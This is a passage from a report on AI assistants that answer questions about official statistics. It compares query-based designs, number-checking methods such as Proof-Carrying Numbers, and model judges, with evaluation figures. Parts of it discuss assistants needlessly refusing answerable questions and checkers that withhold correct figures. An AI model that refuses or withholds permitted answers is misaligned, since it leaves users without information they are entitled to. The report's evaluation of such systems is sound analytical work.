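
In the ECB test, the assistant gave the expected refusal to 50 of the 81 off-topic questions and answered the other 31, or 38%. Petracca and colleagues conclude that it handled such questions effectively, which seems generous. The off-topic questions included small talk, requests for opinions, and questions about datasets that don't exist. The last group is the most likely to produce an invented figure, but the researchers don't report it separately. They also don't report how often the assistant declined a question it could have answered.

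The best figure for needless refusals by a government assistant comes from GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, such as tax and visas, rather than statistics. It uses only official guidance, and in March 2026 its developers announced that they would open it to all users of the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that it answers 88% of the questions within its scope and that its accuracy is 90%. If that accuracy applies to the questions it answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers are merely incomplete.

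The developers noticed that ambiguous wording often left users without an answer, so they had the assistant ask a clarifying question in such cases. This would suit statistics well, since one short question is enough to clear up a request like "What is unemployment in the North?"

Needless refusals may be more common when the evidence is in tables. The system that Tamang and colleagues tested on the Gujarat report wrongly declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 was similarly cautious in the tests by Itai and colleagues.

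Some refusals depend on a search setting. StatsChat's code can discard documents whose cosine distance from the question, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite), is above a threshold. The documentation gives the threshold as 2.0, which discards nothing. The developers call their settings initial guesses, and with this one, even a question about football would retrieve the nearest statistical bulletin. Whether StatsChat declines then depends on the model, which is told to answer "if it can". A lower threshold would stop more irrelevant questions, but it would also block some good ones with unusual wording.

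### What users give up

More than half of the ECB's test questions asked for a value. Petracca and colleagues drew on search logs and requests to the ECB's hotline for the questions, and they believe the mix broadly reflects what users want. An assistant that returns only links would leave most of these users to find the value in a table themselves.

This is a small inconvenience for an economist, but someone who has never used a statistical database may have to choose between raw and adjusted figures, find the right column and notice that the unit is thousands. A visitor who follows a correct link can still copy the South's unemployment rate instead of the North's. A model might have made the same mistake, but the visitor's error won't appear in any test of the assistant. A fair comparison would give people the same questions with a link and with a written answer, and count the wrong figures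 they come away with. None of the evaluations above did this.

Restricting the model makes most sense where a wrong figure would do a lot of harm or where the office can't yet measure its assistant's errors. It also suits questions that a link can answer, such as "Where can I find data on inflation?" For someone who wants one number, a program can copy the cell and its labels from the office's database and display "North, unemployment rate, Q2 2026: 6.5% (provisional)". The model might still choose the wrong cell, but it couldn't change the digits, and the labels would show the reader which cell it chose. The model has to specify exactly what to fetch from the database, as it does in StatGPT and similar systems.

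## Having the model write a database query instead of the number

A structured query is a request in a fixed format that a database can carry out exactly. In an assistant that uses such queries, the language model writes a query specifying what to look up, and the number comes from the statistical office's own database.

### One question as a query

Suppose an office stores the fictional unemployment table in long form, with one value in each row along with its unit and status. To find the North's rate for the second quarter, the model could write this query in SQL, the most common database language:

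```
SELECT value, unit, status
FROM unemployment
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND measure = 'Unemployment rate'
  AND quarter = 'Q2 2026';
```

The first line lists what to return, the second names the table, and the other three narrow the result to a single row. The database returns 6.5, "%" and "provisional". A program can put these values into a sentence template: "The unemployment rate in the North was 6.5% in Q2 2026 (provisional)."

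The effect of a wrong query depends on the mistake. If the model writes "South" instead of the correct region, the database returns 4.0%, and the answer contains a misattributed figure. If the model omits the quarter, the database returns two rows, and the program can ask the user which one they want. If the model queries youth unemployment, no row matches, and the program can reply that the table has no such figure, whereas a model reading the table as text might have invented one.

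The query also records what the model selected, and a program can use it to generate the labels shown beside the number.

SQL queries can also do calculations, including wrong ones such as taking the simple average of the two regional rates. A statistical office that records the unit of every measure can block some of these queries. Lageweg and colleagues use the units in Dutch statistics to reject queries that aggregate percentages.

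### Inserting the value or retyping it

Once the database has returned 6.5, the safer design is to have a program copy the value into the reply. Some systems, such as the ECB's assistant, send the result back to the model to write up, and the model could again change the digits.

Developers let the model retype values because prepared sentences are inflexible. Such sentences work for reporting a single rate, but not for answering "How has unemployment changed since the pandemic, and where is it worst?" One compromise is to have the model write a sentence with a placeholder, such as "The rate rose to [value 1]", and have a program fill in the value. This protects the digits, but the model may still write "rose" when the rate fell. Another compromise, used by a method called Proof-Carrying Numbers, is to let the model retype the number and compare it with the stored one before the reader sees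 it.

### Google's Data Commons experiment

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of each design at Google, using the company's Data Commons repository of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, the United Nations and other public sources. Their models are now very old, but few other studies have measured the steps separately.

In the first method, called retrieval interleaved generation, a model answers from memory but also writes a short question beside each statistic it mentions. A pipeline converts each question into a structured query. It identifies the variable using an embedding search, the place by matching names, and the type of request, such as a ranking, using fixed rules. A program then displays the database's value next to the model's number so the reader can compare them.

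The researchers trained a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma model to do this and asked each 101 questions. The table covers the cases in which the database returned a value:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Values returned | 366 | 114 |
| Database value was right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value was right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both were wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database did far better than the models' memory, but about four in ten of the values it returned were not the right answer. In most of these cases, the interface returned a related statistic, often when Data Commons lacked the exact one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the interface as raising "no fears of hallucinations", because its language model only translates the question and never handles the data. That is a fair reason not to expect invented figures, but readers can still receive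 a real statistic about something else.

The second method is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. A small trained model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, such as "What is the per country life expectancy?", and Data Commons returns a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes an answer from the original question and the tables. This input averaged 38,000 tokens and could reach 348,000. The two columns below differ only in the size of the model that wrote the simpler questions:

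| | Smaller question writer | Larger question writer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with figures from the tables | 24 of 101 | 29 of 101 |
| Figures copied correctly | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Conclusions that were correct | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Conclusions that were wrong | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Conclusions that the data didn't support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

Retyping caused few errors. The percentages correspond to three wrong figures in the first column and two in the second. But the first column's answers contained almost nine figures each, so the three errors could have affected up to three of the 24 answers.

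Conclusions were a much bigger problem. A wrong conclusion might leave a country out of the top five, while an unsupported one might be that a place has many young professionals and families because its median age is 35. The shares of wrong and unsupported conclusions differ greatly between the columns, but their totals are similar (28% and 24%), so the graders may have distinguished between the two categories differently. Having software insert the values would have prevented the five copying errors but would not have changed any of these conclusions.

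The assistant also found usable data for only 24% to 29% of the questions. The most common reasons for failure were that the small model's questions to Data Commons were incomplete or incorrect, or that Data Commons didn't have the data. The researchers report a similar share, 23% to 24%, for the questions the models wrote in the first method, although their counts suggest it was higher. Gemini's memory was a poor fallback. Without Data Commons, it gave figures for only 9% of the questions, and 39% of those figures were right.

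The test was small, and the researchers' own team did most of the grading, but neither limitation could fully account for such a large gap between copying and drawing conclusions.

### What "100% accuracy" could mean

The US federal pilot with a reported accuracy of 100% builds on the software behind Data Commons. According to *Award*, from America's DataHub Consortium, the company BrightQuery received $1.4 million to develop the pilot's chatbot between August 2024 and August 2025. The chatbot's data came from public files, tables and analytical reports.

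The claim in America's DataHub Consortium's summary is "100% accuracy on statistical data return". This most naturally means that the figures the chatbot returned matched the stored ones. The claim is believable, since any program that copies a cell should manage this, but it doesn't show that the chatbot chose the right cells.

One reason for doubt is that AI models continued to have trouble with revisions and with distinguishing the period a figure describes from its publication date, according to the project's own notes in America's DataHub Consortium's *Data Access Alternatives*. This could cause errors with the Canadian maple table, where Quebec's gross value for 2024 changed between editions. If a database keeps both values, a query that specifies only "Quebec, 2024" may return either. Both match a stored value exactly, but someone who wants the current figure needs the newer one.

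The notes recommend storing both dates with every value. The developers also added previews of the source tables to the chatbot's answers. The previews help readers notice an old edition if they know to look for one.

The number of possible mix-ups is likely to grow as chatbots cover more data. *About the NSDS* (NCSES) lists a chatbot among the parts of a planned National Secure Data Service, which would be shared across the US government. *NSDS Navigator* (America's DataHub Consortium, 2026) describes a chatbot that also covers state data.

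### StatGPT and SDMX

StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, is the best-known assistant of this kind for official statistics. EPAM's *Market Research Society report inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools* explains that StatGPT translates a user's question into a query in SDMX. SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange) is a standard from the early 2000s that lets the same kind of query work with data from many organisations.

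An SDMX dataset has a fixed list of dimensions, each with its own list of codes. A query gives a code for each dimension in order. The ECB's identifier for German inflation, ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR, follows this pattern. Replacing DE with IT requests the same series for Italy, and leaving that position blank requests it for every country. In the fictional table, the query for the North's rate might be Q.NORTH.RATE, with the second quarter of 2026 as the period.

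SDMX makes the query easy to write once the assistant knows which dataset and codes it needs, but finding them is harder. Users also ask about other things. StatGPT therefore has several specialised components, which Tebrake and colleagues call agents. One writes queries, one answers questions about statistical concepts, one handles general questions and one lists the available datasets.

Tebrake and colleagues promise that users will get "the exact published figures, every time". This is reasonable if it means that StatGPT shows only published figures, and if software copies the values into the reply. But users won't always get the figure they wanted, because their questions often don't specify exactly which figure they want.

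A user could receive an exact figure from one source or measure and never learn that another would have suited them better. Tebrake's slides illustrate this with a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries", surrounded by 20 places to look, including two separate IMF datasets. Another slide lists possible measures, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income, a GDP price index and a GDP price deflator.

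A specific question can also go wrong. *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024), a presentation about work with several of the organisations behind SDMX, includes the request "PM10 levels produced by industries in the European Community in May 2015". The filters it shows for this request correctly identify the pollutant (PM10, a type of air pollution) and the year, but give the period as the second quarter. A database would return the exact value for April to June. That may be the best available answer if the dataset has no monthly figures, but the user needs to know that it covers three months.

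The IMF published a test of ChatGPT, a competing system, but the summary by Tebrake and colleagues gives no error rate for StatGPT itself. According to EPAM, more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations tried StatGPT 2.0 on eight datasets. To test the "every time" claim, they would need to record how often StatGPT chose the same series as an expert.

### Constrained queries at Statistics Netherlands

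A model that writes a query freely may misspell a code or invent one. *Constrained LLM-Based Query Generation for Question Answering on Official Statistics* (Kouwenhoven, Lageweg and Kruit, 2024) describes a system that makes both errors impossible. The researchers, working with Statistics Netherlands, built it for Dutch questions whose answer is in a single table cell, using the office's 500 most popular tables.

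Their example asks how many customers a fitness centre with no more than three employees had in 2015. The system works as follows:

1. A search finds the ten most relevant tables, the five most relevant measures in each and a selection of dimension codes.
2. The model chooses a table. Its prompt contains only the candidate tables and their descriptions.
3. The system writes a new prompt with that table's measures, and the model chooses one. For the fitness question, this is M001191_2, the number of customers in thousands.
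4. The model chooses a code for each dimension in the same way. WP19114 stands for businesses with up to three employees and 2015JJ00 for the year 2015.
5. A program checks that the query is complete, fetches the cell and produces the answer.

At each choice, the system considers only codes that exist and scores each one by summing the log probabilities the model gives its tokens. This ranks codes in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. For example, a code whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 has a product of 0.30. It ranks above a code with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, whose product is 0.18, even though the second code's first token is more likely.

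If the question leaves something out, the program uses the latest period, the largest area (usually the whole country) and the total for any other dimension. If there is no default, it asks the user. These defaults suit a vague question such as "What is unemployment in the North?" But if someone asks about young people and the model leaves the age group out of the query, the program returns the figure for all ages. The reply should therefore state every assumption.

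Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the system "will not hallucinate", and it can't invent a value. But on their main test, the best version chose the expected table for only 63% of questions, and no version chose the expected measure for more than 42%. The system also tries to answer every question, so even a nonsensical one gets a real Dutch statistic. They recommend adding a confidence threshold below which the system would decline to answer.

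Those scores are somewhat too low, because more than one cell can answer the same question. When GPT-3.5 rated the relevance of the answers from 0 to 1, the best average was 0.71, though a check against human ratings suggested that GPT-3.5's ratings were slightly too high. The language model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and it added little. Taking the top search result at every step found the right table for 58% of questions and the right measure for 39%.

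### What stronger models do with Dutch tables

In November 2026, Lageweg and colleagues published a harder test with much stronger models. Their benchmark, LOCuST, has 2,559 questions over 2,241 English and Dutch tables from Statistics Netherlands. Some questions need a single value, while others need a sum, a proportion or data from two tables. A program generated the queries, GPT-4.1 drafted a question for each, and four Statistics Netherlands experts checked or rewrote the questions.

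The researchers tested four models, including Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT 6 Sol, on 607 of the questions. In one condition, they gave each model descriptions of the right tables, so it only had to choose the measures and codes and write the SQL. The share of questions for which a model selected all the right observations ranged from 31% for Llama 4 Maverick to 70% for GPT 6.

Yet the models' execution accuracy, the standard score for SQL tests, was never above 16%. This score compares the output of the model's query with the expected output and gives no credit for a partial match. One question was how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in the town of Amstelveen received in 2010. GPT 6 returned only the right value, but the expected output also had columns for the region, year and sector, so the answer scored zero.

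For 17% to 53% of questions, depending on the model and language, the model got the right data and values but failed because of the output format. Counting these as passes gives at most 69% in any run. That is a much fairer measure of the models than 16%, although an office would still not want to publish answers with that accuracy.

Lageweg and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for choosing the right measures and dimension codes. It combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the expected choices that the model made. For English questions, the averages were:

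| Model | Right tables given | Search supplied the tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The score gives credit for each correct part of a query, so 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of answers were right. The query for the North's unemployment rate has three parts: the measure, the region and the quarter. A query with "South" instead of "North" gets two of the three right and scores 0.67, but its answer is wrong. The table is more useful for showing how much the models' scores fall when they depend on a search. The best search found 71% of the needed tables among its top five results in English and 61% in Dutch.

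When the models had the right tables, their most common mistake was choosing the wrong dimension codes. Queries lacked an expected code in 18% to 23% of cases in English and 27% to 35% in Dutch, and usually contained a wrong code in its place. All four models chose wrong dimensions for the same 45 English and 79 Dutch questions, so having several models vote wouldn't fix those errors. Some of the questions may be ambiguous, but the experts tried to remove ambiguous ones and thought the English questions gave more detail than real users would.

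About 6.5% of the queries couldn't run, for instance because they named a column that didn't exist. These failures are the least harmful, since the user gets no number, and the easiest to repair, but LOCuST gave each model one prompt and one attempt. An assistant that could read the error message, look up codes and try again would probably do better.

### Letting the model try again

Suleymanli, Rogiers and colleagues (2025) tested repeated attempts on a related task in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*. They asked models to draw 25 charts from Statistics Netherlands data and graded the results with yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had chosen the right columns and filters. OpenAI's o1 scored 7.4 out of 10 for handling the data, the highest among models given a single attempt. Claude 3.7 scored 9.4 when it could inspect the data, run its code, look at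 the chart and revise it.

Part of that gap may come from the difference between the models, since Claude 3.7 had no single-attempt test and the 6.7 score for one attempt came from the older Claude 3.5. The search also ranked the expected table first for only 36% of the questions, although the researchers considered most of the top results good alternatives. Retrying helps when code crashes or a chart has an obvious gap, but it is less likely to help when the model requests the wrong age group and receives a plausible number.

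### Connecting general assistants to official data

Many people will ask ChatGPT or Claude about unemployment and never visit a statistical office's website. Offices can now give these assistants direct access to their databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and other AI companies have adopted. The office runs an MCP server, a program that offers the assistant a set of tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs.

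Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues built two of these servers for the US government in 2025 and describe them in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. One covers CDC PLACES, a collection of local health estimates. If a user asks what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018, the model finds a suitable tool and fills in the year, the measure and the type of area. The server turns these into a query, and the database returns the value. The model then retypes the value in its reply.

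In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 answered none of ten questions about PLACES without the server and all ten correctly with it. The second server covered federal spending. Of 19 questions within its scope, the model got 17 right and one partly right, and it failed on the remaining one because part of the database service was down. Seven of the 19 were about definitions and methods, which the model could often answer from web pages anyway.

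Mendoza and colleagues also pasted the database's response into ChatGPT's prompt, and ChatGPT read the values correctly. The test used only six questions for each dataset, too few to rule out occasional errors.

The server's tools can help prevent misreadings of the data. For example, the 2024 release of PLACES describes 2022, and ChatGPT often confused the two years without the server. Many measures also have a raw and an age-adjusted version. In Wayne County, Michigan, 19.4% of adults experienced food insecurity in 2022, or 20.3% after adjustment for age, so the tool has to make clear which figure it returns.

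Retrieving two exact values is sometimes not enough to compare them. In an earlier round, the researchers asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County had a higher rate of diabetes. Cameron's published rate is slightly higher, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the counties differ. An assistant that fetched only the two rates would wrongly answer Cameron.

The most worrying result came from three questions about federal spending that the server's tools didn't cover. The model had tended to give no answer to these without the server, but when it had the server it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and confidently gave a wrong answer. Three questions are too few to measure how often this happens, but it could affect any office that puts only some of its data on a server.

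India's National Statistics Office launched a trial server in February 2026. According to MyInd's *NSO launches Beta MCP server to make government data AI-ready* (2026), the server began with seven data products, including the labour force survey, consumer prices and the national accounts. A question about any other product is in the same position as those three questions. Google launched a server for Data Commons in September 2025, and Google's *We're making public data more usable for AI developers* (2025) links it to the aim of reducing hallucinations.

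Connecting a model to data gives it access to the numbers, but not necessarily to an explanation of them. FCSM (2025), guidance from a US federal committee on statistical methods, warns that preparing data for machines can address its format but overlook its meaning. Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) describes pilots in Brazil and Uruguay whose servers also include tools that explain which questions the data can answer and how. The foundation warns that without that context, an AI system will often fill the gap itself.

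An office can write those explanations and make sure its server sends the right unit, period and footnotes. But users of India's server connect through an AI application they choose, and that application determines whether the value is inserted directly or retyped by the model, and whether "provisional" appears in the reply.

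## Checking each number before it is displayed

When a language model retypes a value from a database, software can compare the two numbers before the reader sees the answer. Solatorio (2025), of the World Bank, describes a way to do this in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*.

### From a stored value to a check mark

PCN works in four steps:

1. The data server gives every value it returns an identifier. The value, its identifier and its labels (indicator, place, period and unit) together make up a "claim".
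2. The developer instructs the model to put each number it takes from the data inside a tag containing the claim's identifier.
3. The display software looks up the identifier and compares the number in the tag with the stored value, using a rule that the developer or the statistical office has chosen.
4. If the number passes, the software adds a check mark. If it fails, or if no claim has that identifier, the software adds a warning. A number without a tag appears as ordinary text.

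For the fictional unemployment table, the model might write:

```
The unemployment rate in the North was <claim id="north-q2">6.5</claim>%.
```

The paper gives four rules for the comparison. If *x* is the number in the tag and *v* is the stored value, then *x* passes under each rule when:

- Exact: *x* = *v*
- Rounding to *d* decimal places: round(*x*, *d*) = round(*v*, *d*)
- Alias: *x* × *s* = *v* for some permitted multiplier *s*, such as 1,000
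- Tolerance: |*x* − *v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*|), and the text has a word such as "about"

In the paper's example, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412 and the model writes 5.69%. The model's figure fails the exact rule, so the software puts a warning beside it even though it is correctly rounded. The figure passes the rounding rule with two decimal places, because both numbers round to 5.69.

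The tolerance rule allows a difference of up to δ or ρ times the value, whichever is larger. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the limit for this value is 0.02 × 5.692, or about 0.114. "About 5.8%" is 0.108 away and passes, but "5.8%" without "about" fails.

Solatorio suggests the exact rule for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth. Rounding makes more sense for most official statistics, since readers don't need 14 decimal places. But the formula is flawed because it rounds both the model's number and the stored value. If the developer allows rounding to whole numbers, a model that writes 6.4% passes against a stored value of 5.7%, since both round to 6. Requiring the model's number to equal the rounded stored value, *x* = round(*v*, *d*), would fix this.

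The alias rule lets 51.6 match a stored value of 51,600, but the formula is the same whether the next word is "thousand" or "million". The software has to check that word separately.

### What the mark guarantees

The paper's soundness theorem states that if the software marks a number as verified, some retrieved claim matches that number under the chosen rule. The proof is short because the software adds the mark only after finding a match. Under the exact rule, an altered rate of 6.4% can't get a check mark if the model tags the North's cell. An invented 14.2% can get one only if a retrieved cell happens to contain 14.2 and the model tags that cell.

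The theorem covers the number but not the sentence around it. Suppose the model writes:

```
The unemployment rate in the North was <claim id="south-q2">4.0</claim>%.
```

The South's cell contains 4.0, so the software marks the number as verified. PCN would catch this misattributed figure only if the model had tagged the North's cell while writing the South's value, but a model that reads the wrong row will probably take the identifier from that row too. If the search returned last year's table, a figure copied from it also gets a check mark.

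The paper's example has a smaller problem of this kind. The model wrote that growth in the Philippines "is projected to be 5.69%", but nothing in the retrieved record describes the figure as a projection. The model seems to have added "projected", which PCN cannot check.

This gap may matter more than the errors PCN prevents. *NumTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents that write financial analysis, checks each number's value separately from its "binding", the company, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the failing claims in *NumTrace* had an acceptable value but the wrong binding.

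PCN's software already has each claim's place and period, so it could print them beside the number, as in "4.0% (South, Q2 2026)".

### Untagged and calculated numbers

PCN depends on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio says that early experiments gave "reasonable recall", but the paper reports no measured tagging rate. Even at a 95% tagging rate, only about 36% of answers with 20 numbers would have every number tagged (0.95^20), assuming omissions are independent.

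Readers should treat a number without a mark with caution, but it looks just like the numbers they read elsewhere. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes a model's failure to follow the tagging format as a detectable error. However, the paper's sample code looks only for tags, so it leaves untagged numbers unchanged. A stricter program could search the answer for digits outside tags and hide them or add a warning, with exceptions for numbers such as years.

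PCN also cannot check derived figures. No cell contains the 7.1% rise in the number of unemployed people in the North, so there is no claim to compare it with. Solatorio leaves this to future work and suggests that software could recalculate such figures from the cells. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* describes existing tools on the bank's data server that summarise series and rank or compare countries. If the server gave each computed result an identifier, PCN could check it like any other value. The public code, in the World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository, includes a ready-made connector for the tool that fetches individual observations.

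Solatorio also warns that users may think a check mark covers the whole answer. The World Bank now uses PCN in Data360 Chat, its assistant for development data, and offers it as an option in an open-source chatbot for other organisations. That chatbot's introduction, *Data AI Chatbot*, presents PCN under the heading "See which numbers you can trust", which encourages users to read too much into the check mark. The World Bank's user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, is more careful, saying that PCN doesn't replace the user's judgement and advising users to confirm the definitions of derived figures. Neither page reports how often the models tag their numbers or how users interpret the marks.

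The closest measured test, in *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), is of a different system, in which a program chose credit cards for households and language models explained the choices. Each model also listed the numbers it used, and software checked whether every listed number exactly matched one from the program. Across 150 explanations per model, the software found 388 number errors by GPT-4o-mini, 182 by Llama 3.3 70B and none by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A strong model can therefore copy numbers and follow a strict format very reliably, at least for this task.

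Some of the weaker models' errors were only differences in format, such as 2400.0 in place of 2400.00. Three human raters reviewed a sample that included 15 items the software had rejected, and all three accepted four of them, mostly for this reason. The software also passed one claim because the model had listed nothing for it to check, and all three raters rejected that claim.

### Letting software fill in the values

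Software can also insert the stored value, so that the model never types the number. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called *SymGen*, in which the model writes the name of a data field, such as `north.rate.q2`, where the number should go. A program replaces the name with the stored value, 6.5, and the reader can hover over the number to see which field it came from.

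The researchers tested the method on reports of basketball games, whose statistics contain many similar numbers. In 20 games, GPT-3.5 chose the right field for 99.77% of its references and GPT-4 for 99.52%. They also tried linking the numbers to fields by searching the finished text for matching values, but this was right only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because many fields contain the same number.

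The model can write a field name that doesn't exist. This happened in up to 4% of the texts, depending on the model and task, and the program then printed "undefined". This failure is fairly safe because the reader can see that something is missing.

The unusual format also made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it had no examples to follow, while GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%. Current models would probably lose much less.

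SymGen can also handle some derived figures. The model writes a formula with field names, and the program calculates the result. But the formula or the field can be wrong, and the model can still type a number directly into the text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct value may be false.

The researchers also tested whether references help people find errors. Sixty participants each checked four game reports against the statistics, two with references they could inspect and two without. To create the false reports, the researchers replaced a reference with one to another field that had a slightly different value. The errors were therefore misattributed figures, which PCN marks as verified.

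With references, participants took 20% less time on average and felt more confident, but they were no more likely to find the errors. This suggests that readers may not catch misattributed figures by hovering over a check mark. Labels printed in the answer might work better, since readers wouldn't have to look for them, but the study didn't test this.

### Errors stopped and answers withheld

PCN and SymGen need values with identifiers or field names. An assistant that reads PDFs may have neither, so its developer may want a checker that reads a finished answer and decides whether to display it. A checker can let a wrong figure through or withhold a right one, and anyone buying such a system should ask for both rates:

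Errors stopped = wrong figures withheld / all wrong figures

Right figures lost = right figures withheld / all right figures

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong, and the office can choose between two checkers:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 80% (40 of 50) | 96% (48 of 50) |
| Right figures lost | 2% (19 of 950) | 20% (190 of 950) |
| Figures displayed | 941 | 762 |
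| Wrong figures among those displayed | 10 (1.1%) | 2 (0.3%) |

Checker B stops eight more errors but withholds 171 more correct figures. It is the better choice only if displaying a wrong figure does more than about 21 times (171 / 8) as much harm as withholding a correct one. That could be true of a figure that determines a pension increase, but probably not of a figure for last year's maple harvest.

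A vendor that reports only the accuracy of the displayed figures makes checker B look better by leaving out how many correct figures it withholds. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about text. A system can raise the share of its statements that are supported by dropping the difficult ones, so an evaluation has to count the correct statements it removes.

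The value of a checker also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 5 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, checker A would stop 4 of them and withhold 20 correct figures.

For PCN, which marks numbers without hiding them, the equivalent rates are the shares of wrong and correct figures that don't get a check mark. It makes sense to ask for the first rate separately for misattributed, altered and invented figures, because a system could have a high average and still stop almost no misattributed ones.

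### A second model as judge

A popular checker is a second language model, which reads the question, the evidence and the answer and judges whether the answer is right. It can process the whole sentence, so it could detect that 4.0% belongs to the South. But it can also misread the table, just as the first model did.

Guan and colleagues compared such a judge with their own system, FinVerify. FinVerify uses a language model to extract each number's period, unit and source, and a program then applies fixed rules to them. The program accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if it finds a violation, and otherwise gives no verdict.

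The table shows the results on two sets of answers. The first has 357 analyses of company finances by AI agents, of which 190 were wrong. The second comes from FinQA, a collection of questions, each with a short passage and a table. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and rates, and count an answer as withheld if the checker rejected it or declined to decide. The FinQA rows leave out replies with no usable figure.

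| Answers | Checker | Errors stopped | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company analyses | Model judge | 37% | 7% |
| Company analyses | FinVerify | 89% | 59% |
| FinQA | Model judge | 72% | 69% |
| FinQA | FinVerify | 47% | 18% |

The judge accepted 120 of the 190 wrong company analyses, but on FinQA it rejected 333 right answers. It was close to useless on FinQA, because withholding 70% of the answers at random would have stopped about as many errors and lost about as many right answers. FinVerify stopped far more errors in the company analyses than the judge did, but it also withheld more than half of the right analyses.

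The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it was given no examples. On the company analyses it was also given less evidence than FinVerify, so a stronger judge with the same evidence would probably do better. FinVerify had another advantage on those analyses, because the researchers had designed its checks after studying the same 190 errors.

FinVerify did best on questions about subtotals in company accounts, where it could recalculate the answer from official filings. It accepted one of 96 wrong answers and rejected 17 of roughly 500 right ones, while the judge rejected 247 right ones. An earlier system, *VeriFin* (2026), takes the same approach, which should suit a statistical office because the office has the authoritative values. But *FinVerBench* (2026) points out that a rule-based checker catches every violation its rules cover but can't distinguish errors from the noise in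 real data. In an official table, for example, the regional figures may not add up to the national total because the office has rounded each number.

Judges can also miss simple reading errors. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look for places where other models had cited the wrong table value or skipped a row. The response sometimes misled the judge into missing the error, so the researchers gave it the correct answer to each question. Its verdicts were then 92.67% accurate. A live assistant can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer to give the judge.

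The researchers therefore trained a small model to find the errors without seeing the correct answer. Training raised its F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2%. F1 combines the share of errors that a checker finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 78%, the checker would also flag 22% of the good passages, since half of the test passages contained errors. At these rates, it would block 39 of the 50 wrong figures among the 1,000 above, along with 209 correct ones.

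This critic is more useful for triggering another attempt than for withholding answers. When Yang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite the passages the critic rejected, the share of its responses with a reading error fell from 14.0% to 10.1% on one set of questions. The share of its final answers that were correct rose only from 77.1% to 78.3%.

Two model judges can agree that a claim matches the data and still miss problems. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model wrote short claims about OECD statistics, and only those that two model judges found consistent with the data were kept. Human reviewers then rated 87% of a sample of the English claims as good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones. Some of the faults were minor problems of wording,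 so these percentages don't show how often the figures were wrong. An office that publishes in several languages should test its judge in each of them.

A checker that scores well on its developer's own data may do worse on other data. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge numerical claims against documents from the web. It scored 0.945 out of 1 on claims the researchers had set aside from their training data, but 0.42 on the official test.

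### Asking the same question several times

A developer can also run the same model several times and compare the answers. If a model gets the North's rate right 97% of the time and its errors are random, the chance that at least two of three answers are wrong is about 0.3%. Repetition also exposes some guesses. The offline Llama model that gave a different figure for Britain's 1973 GDP growth in each of four runs would have failed this check.

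Repetition doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance because the column headings are confusing.

Yang and colleagues tested choosing the most common of eight answers on questions for which some of a model's responses had a reading error and others didn't. On questions about Wikipedia tables, this raised the accuracy of the Qwen model from 64.6% to 70.8% and that of Llama 4 Scout from 57.0% to 64.1%. On FinQA, Qwen improved only from 54.6% to 56.9%. Most of the wrong answers remained, and the method took up to eight times as much computation as generating one response.

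Each run should start in a new conversation, because Yang and colleagues found that once a model has made a reading error, it often repeats it later in the same response. Asking "are you sure?" at the end of an answer is therefore a weaker test than asking the question afresh.

Two runs can give different answers that are both correct. Someone who asks "What is unemployment in the North?" could get 6.5% in one run and 51,600 people in the next.

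## What a wrong official figure does to the people who rely on it

No check catches every wrong figure, so some will reach readers. The harm depends on what people do with them and whether anyone notices the mistake in time.

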